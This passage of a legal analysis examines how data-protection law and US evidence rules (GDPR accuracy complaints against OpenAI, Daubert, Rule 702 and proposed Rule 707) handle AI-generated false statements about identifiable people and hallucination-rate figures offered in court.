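The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, contains the same accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has cited this principle in two complaints about ChatGPT.

ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, as having murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The output used his full name, mentioned a prison sentence and included some details that resembled his real life. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results about him.

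The Norwegian authority did not decide the case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads, and OpenAI's main European office is in Ireland. By 30 June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority, according to noyb. In roughly November 2026, about 20 months after the filing, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending.

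The earlier complaint, from April 2024, was much less serious. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a person, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date but could block certain prompts, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports. The Austrian authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. In September 2024 it decided that the case did not belong to Austria alone, and in January 2025 the Irish commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The case was still pending in late 2025.

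The researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed a complaint against OpenAI in Poland in August 2023. He says he did not go to the Irish regulator partly because OpenAI's Irish company had no decision-making powers at the time.

These cases have left open whether every invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data. Jansen asks this question in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement seems factual or fictional. Under that test, an obviously fictional story about Whitlock as a pirate might fall outside the law, but a summary of a newspaper article about her would be hard to present as fiction.

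It is also unclear what correcting an invented statement would involve. Unlike a newspaper archive, a language model may have no stored sentence to change, and it can generate a new version of the accusation at the next request. ChatGPT no longer repeats the murder story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to its access to internet search. If so, the model may still produce the story when it answers without searching. A regulator that ordered a correction would need to send repeated neutral requests, with and without search, to know whether the company had complied.

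### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

An expert who wants to present an invention rate in a US federal court has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering the evidence must show that, more likely than not, it meets four conditions:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
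4. The expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges factors for assessing the method behind expert testimony. They include whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges don't have to apply every factor. Many state courts follow similar rules.

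If an expert offers the 2% invention rate as a measurement, the relevant error under *Daubert* is the error in measuring that rate, rather than the 2% itself. It includes the grader's mistakes and the margin of error from sampling documents. The invention rate would be the relevant error rate if someone offered an AI summary as proof of its contents. For example, if a hospital used an AI summary of 3,000 pages of records to prove what treatment a patient had received, the judge would want to know how often the system invents treatments.

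*Daubert* also requires the evidence to fit the question in the case. The plaintiffs blamed their birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges excluded the plaintiffs' expert evidence partly because it did not show that the drug at least doubled the risk. Even if the drug caused a smaller increase, something else could still be the more likely cause of a particular child's injury. An expert who offered the 2% rate to prove the Whitlock summary accurate or false would have the same problem, since the rate is an average over other documents.

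Neither side in *Walters* offered a measured rate of false accusations, so the court never had to answer these questions.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, including testimony that relies on AI. It doesn't clearly apply when someone offers a program's output without an expert, or through an employee who only ran the program. The federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to cover these cases. The original text, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted basic scientific instruments.

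The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert witnesses, especially in criminal cases.

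In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but did not send it forward, as its chair, Judge Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The new draft covers "a product of artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. It would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

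Proposed Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts in October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

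If the new draft became law, it would probably cover automated graders. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and a classifier such as HHEM predicts whether a summary is consistent with its source. A maker that offered the court HHEM scores for 7,700 summaries, with no expert to present them, would have to show that the scores were reliable. If an expert presented them, Rule 702 would apply instead, as it does now.

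The draft rule less clearly covers a grader's verdict on a single summary. It applies only to evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An ordinary witness can read a short article and confirm that it mentions no allegations, so a grader's score for the Whitlock summary might fall outside the rule. Jurors would also have little use for the score, because they can compare the two texts themselves.

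The rule shouldn't stop Whitlock from showing the court the summary itself. She would offer it to prove what the system wrote, which she argues is false, so its reliability as a source of information does not matter.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution, proposed by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them as proof that it is true, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend this rule, with its exceptions, to what an AI system "told" a witness. The Whitlock summary would still be usable, because she isn't offering it as true. The rule would apply to the AI's claim that 2.8 million users had received false information about Starbuck, because he relies on it as true. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker,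 and nobody can cross-examine a program.

### A leaderboard figure in court

Suppose the maker's 2% rate comes from a leaderboard like Vectara's, which uses secret articles and a grader that the leaderboard's owner sells. The maker offers the rate as evidence through an expert, and Whitlock's lawyer objects.

| Question for the judge | Answer for the leaderboard figure |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | They can test the grader on other texts if they pay for it, but they can't repeat the measurement on the secret articles. |
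| What is its error rate? | The sampling margin is easy to calculate. The grader's mistakes on these articles are unknown unless people have labelled a sample of the summaries. |
| Have other experts reviewed it? | Researchers may have reviewed the general approach, or an open version of the grader, but not this measurement. |
| Do fixed standards control it? | The prompt and the passing score may be fixed, but the grader may have changed between versions. |
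| Do specialists accept it? | Many people use such leaderboards to compare models, which is different from accepting them as a measure of harm. |
| Does it fit the case? | It counts every kind of invention, in summaries of other documents, under conditions that may differ from the product's. |

The notes to the Rule 707 draft, which are not law, suggest similar questions. A judge would consider whether developers had validated the system in conditions like those in the case, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it. A secret set of articles makes all three hard to establish.

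The maker's best reply is to compare its model with rivals on the same leaderboard, only as evidence that it took reasonable care. A ranking can be sound even when the rates are wrong, so an expert could leave out the 2% and testify only that the model did much better than most of its competitors. This argument would be weak if the gap were only a few points.

Whitlock could also offer the rate for the limited purpose of showing that the maker expected errors, although after *Walters* that alone would probably not prove negligence. Whether the true rate was 1% or 4% matters little for this purpose, so the grader's errors are not a good reason to exclude the rate.

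The maker might also claim that someone forged the reader's screenshot. At present, the reader's testimony that it is genuine would normally be enough for a jury to see it. Furman's committee is holding in reserve a draft rule on AI forgeries. Under that draft, the maker would first need evidence that the screenshot was fabricated with generative AI, and a general claim that screenshots are easy to fake would not be enough. Whitlock would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not genuine. A measured rate of invented accusations in summaries of similar articles could help her show that.

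The judge has to decide first whether the method is reliable enough for the purpose the maker has chosen. The maker could argue that any remaining flaws affect only how much weight the figure deserves, and *Daubert* gives that argument some support by describing cross-examination and opposing evidence as the usual ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". But the judges who write the rules amended Rule 702 in 2023 because many courts had been leaving questions of reliability to the jury.

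The judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. That risk is serious here, because jurors could easily take a 2% invention rate to mean a 98% chance that the summary about Whitlock was accurate. If the judge admits the figure, jurors should hear that it is an average over other documents, and that they may use it to assess the maker's care or knowledge but not to decide whether the sentence about her is true.

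A court can reduce the secrecy before trial by ordering the leaderboard's owner to show Whitlock's expert the articles, the summaries and the grader's scores, on condition that the expert keeps them confidential. The expert could then label a random sample of the summaries, correct the rate for the grader's mistakes, and count how many of the inventions accuse a named person.
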